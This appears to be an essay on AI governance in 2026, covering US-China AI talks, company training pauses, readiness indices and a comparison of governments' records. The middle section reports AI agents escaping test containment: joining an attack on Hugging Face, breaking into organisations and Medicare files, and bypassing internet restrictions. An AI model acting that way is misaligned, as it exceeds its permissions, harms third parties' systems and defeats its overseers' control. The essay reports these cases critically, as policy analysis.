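In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives a good reason for the channel. If an American company's agents broke into sensitive Chinese systems during a test, Washington would need a way to persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But how well the channel works depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end, and neither was clear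 in November.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting contains this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

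None of this limits what either country may build, and Trump says he opposes any global regulation of AI. A communication channel is much easier to agree on than a limit, because both sides gain from it and neither has to trust the other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, almost nine years before they first agreed to limit long-range nuclear missiles.

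### The companies

AI companies' record is at least as uneven as any government's. They have been extremely good at making models more capable. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles in under five months, which is both a sign of that success and a warning. In October 2026, AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and governments and companies around the world took sites offline while they protected themselves.

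The same companies have been poor at confining their agents to tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models when more than 700 of their agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Virkkunen has also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models.

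OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents had done, and a company can't respond to an escape it hasn't detected, however willing it is. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It didn't discover the earlier intrusion into Medicare's files, which happened in June, until August.

The companies responded once they knew. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. But on 20 September, after OpenAI had resumed training, another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported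 in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

The pauses are evidence that an AI company can stop, at least briefly, despite competition. They are weaker evidence that the companies can fix the problem, since one pause failed to prevent another escape. The shelved release is more encouraging, because OpenAI found that fault in its own tests and acted before the public could use the model.

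The record is probably uneven partly because companies can see progress in capability every day, in test scores and sales, whereas containment has no visible result until it fails. Incentives also differ. Former employees told the British committee that commercial pressure discourages staff from raising concerns, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Each company also sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it. Some company leaders now want outside rules. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed principles for AI legislation in November, including audits and measures to manage the pace of development.

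### Rankings of readiness

Two well-known indices rank countries by how ready they are for AI. One is the *Government AI Readiness Index*, published by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Its 2024 edition scored 188 governments on how ready they were to use AI in public services, using 40 indicators of the government itself, the country's technology companies, and its data and infrastructure. The United States came first.

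The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index* scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policies, innovation and trade, and regulation and ethics. Singapore scored highest, just ahead of Denmark and the United States. The regulation and ethics score, which sounds closest to handling danger, mainly reflects how well a country's laws suit digital business and how effective its government is in general.

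Both indices therefore mostly measure a country's ability to benefit from AI. Neither measures whether the government could detect a dangerous model or stop its release. The scores also largely reflect wealth. When the IMF published its index in 2024, rich economies averaged about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and low-income countries averaged about 0.32.

Nobody appears to have tested either index against how well governments have handled AI incidents. A good test isn't possible yet, because only a few governments have had a serious incident and they all rank fairly high. The Global Health Security Index, which also ranked the United States first, is a reason not to accept forecasts based on either index without testing them.

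### An uneven record, or only the easy part?

The governments' records can be compared on the first four tasks. None of these governments has agreed with a rival to limit AI development.

| Government | Measuring models | Writing rules | Enforcing rules | Responding to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Strong | No frontier AI law | Nothing to enforce | Relies on voluntary reports |
| European Union | Relies heavily on companies' answers | Law in force, partly delayed | Begun, but no fines | Duty to report, but an incomplete picture |
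| United States (federal) | Small budget | Voluntary accord | Little to enforce | Duty to report under study |
| Australia | New institute | Bill due in 2027 | No regulator yet | Late warning, quick review |

On one reading, the table shows that competence at handling AI is uneven. Britain is better than the EU at finding out what models can do, but the EU is well ahead in making and enforcing rules. If competence were a single quantity and both were trying equally hard at everything, one of them should usually be ahead on both. The companies are even more uneven, since those that build the most capable agents have repeatedly lost track of them.

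Britain's and the EU's records differ at least partly because their priorities did, which weakens this reading. Britain funded a testing institute and put off a law, while the EU spent years negotiating one. The companies' failures are better evidence of uneven ability, because an AI company has strong reasons not to let its agents break into other people's computers. Even so, a company that wanted containment as much as capability would probably have spent more on containment.

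On the other reading, the differences between governments matter less than what they have in common. The clearest success, AISI, is in a task that a small team with enough money can do. Results get worse as tasks require more cooperation and a method that nobody has yet. Governments could therefore all find the same tasks hard and have managed only the easier ones, which would be compatible with a single competence factor. It would also be consistent with Soares's pessimistic forecast, which depends on the hardest tasks.

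But the failures at the hard tasks have been of different kinds. The companies tried to contain their agents and failed. Hardly anyone has tried to negotiate a limit on AI development, so the absence of one is evidence about what governments want but little evidence about what they could achieve. Responding to a severe incident is also untested. Albanese called the Medicare intrusion minor, and a government that handles a minor intrusion slowly might move much faster, or do much worse, if an agent shut down hospitals.

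The second reading fits the most important tasks, but it doesn't explain the contrast between Britain and the EU. It also draws attention to time, which the comparison of tasks leaves out. Burnham wants world leaders to sign an agreement on AI at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, a year after he announced the plan. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, AI will be able to complete tasks more than five times as long by the summit as it could when he announced the plan. Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait until the summit to act.
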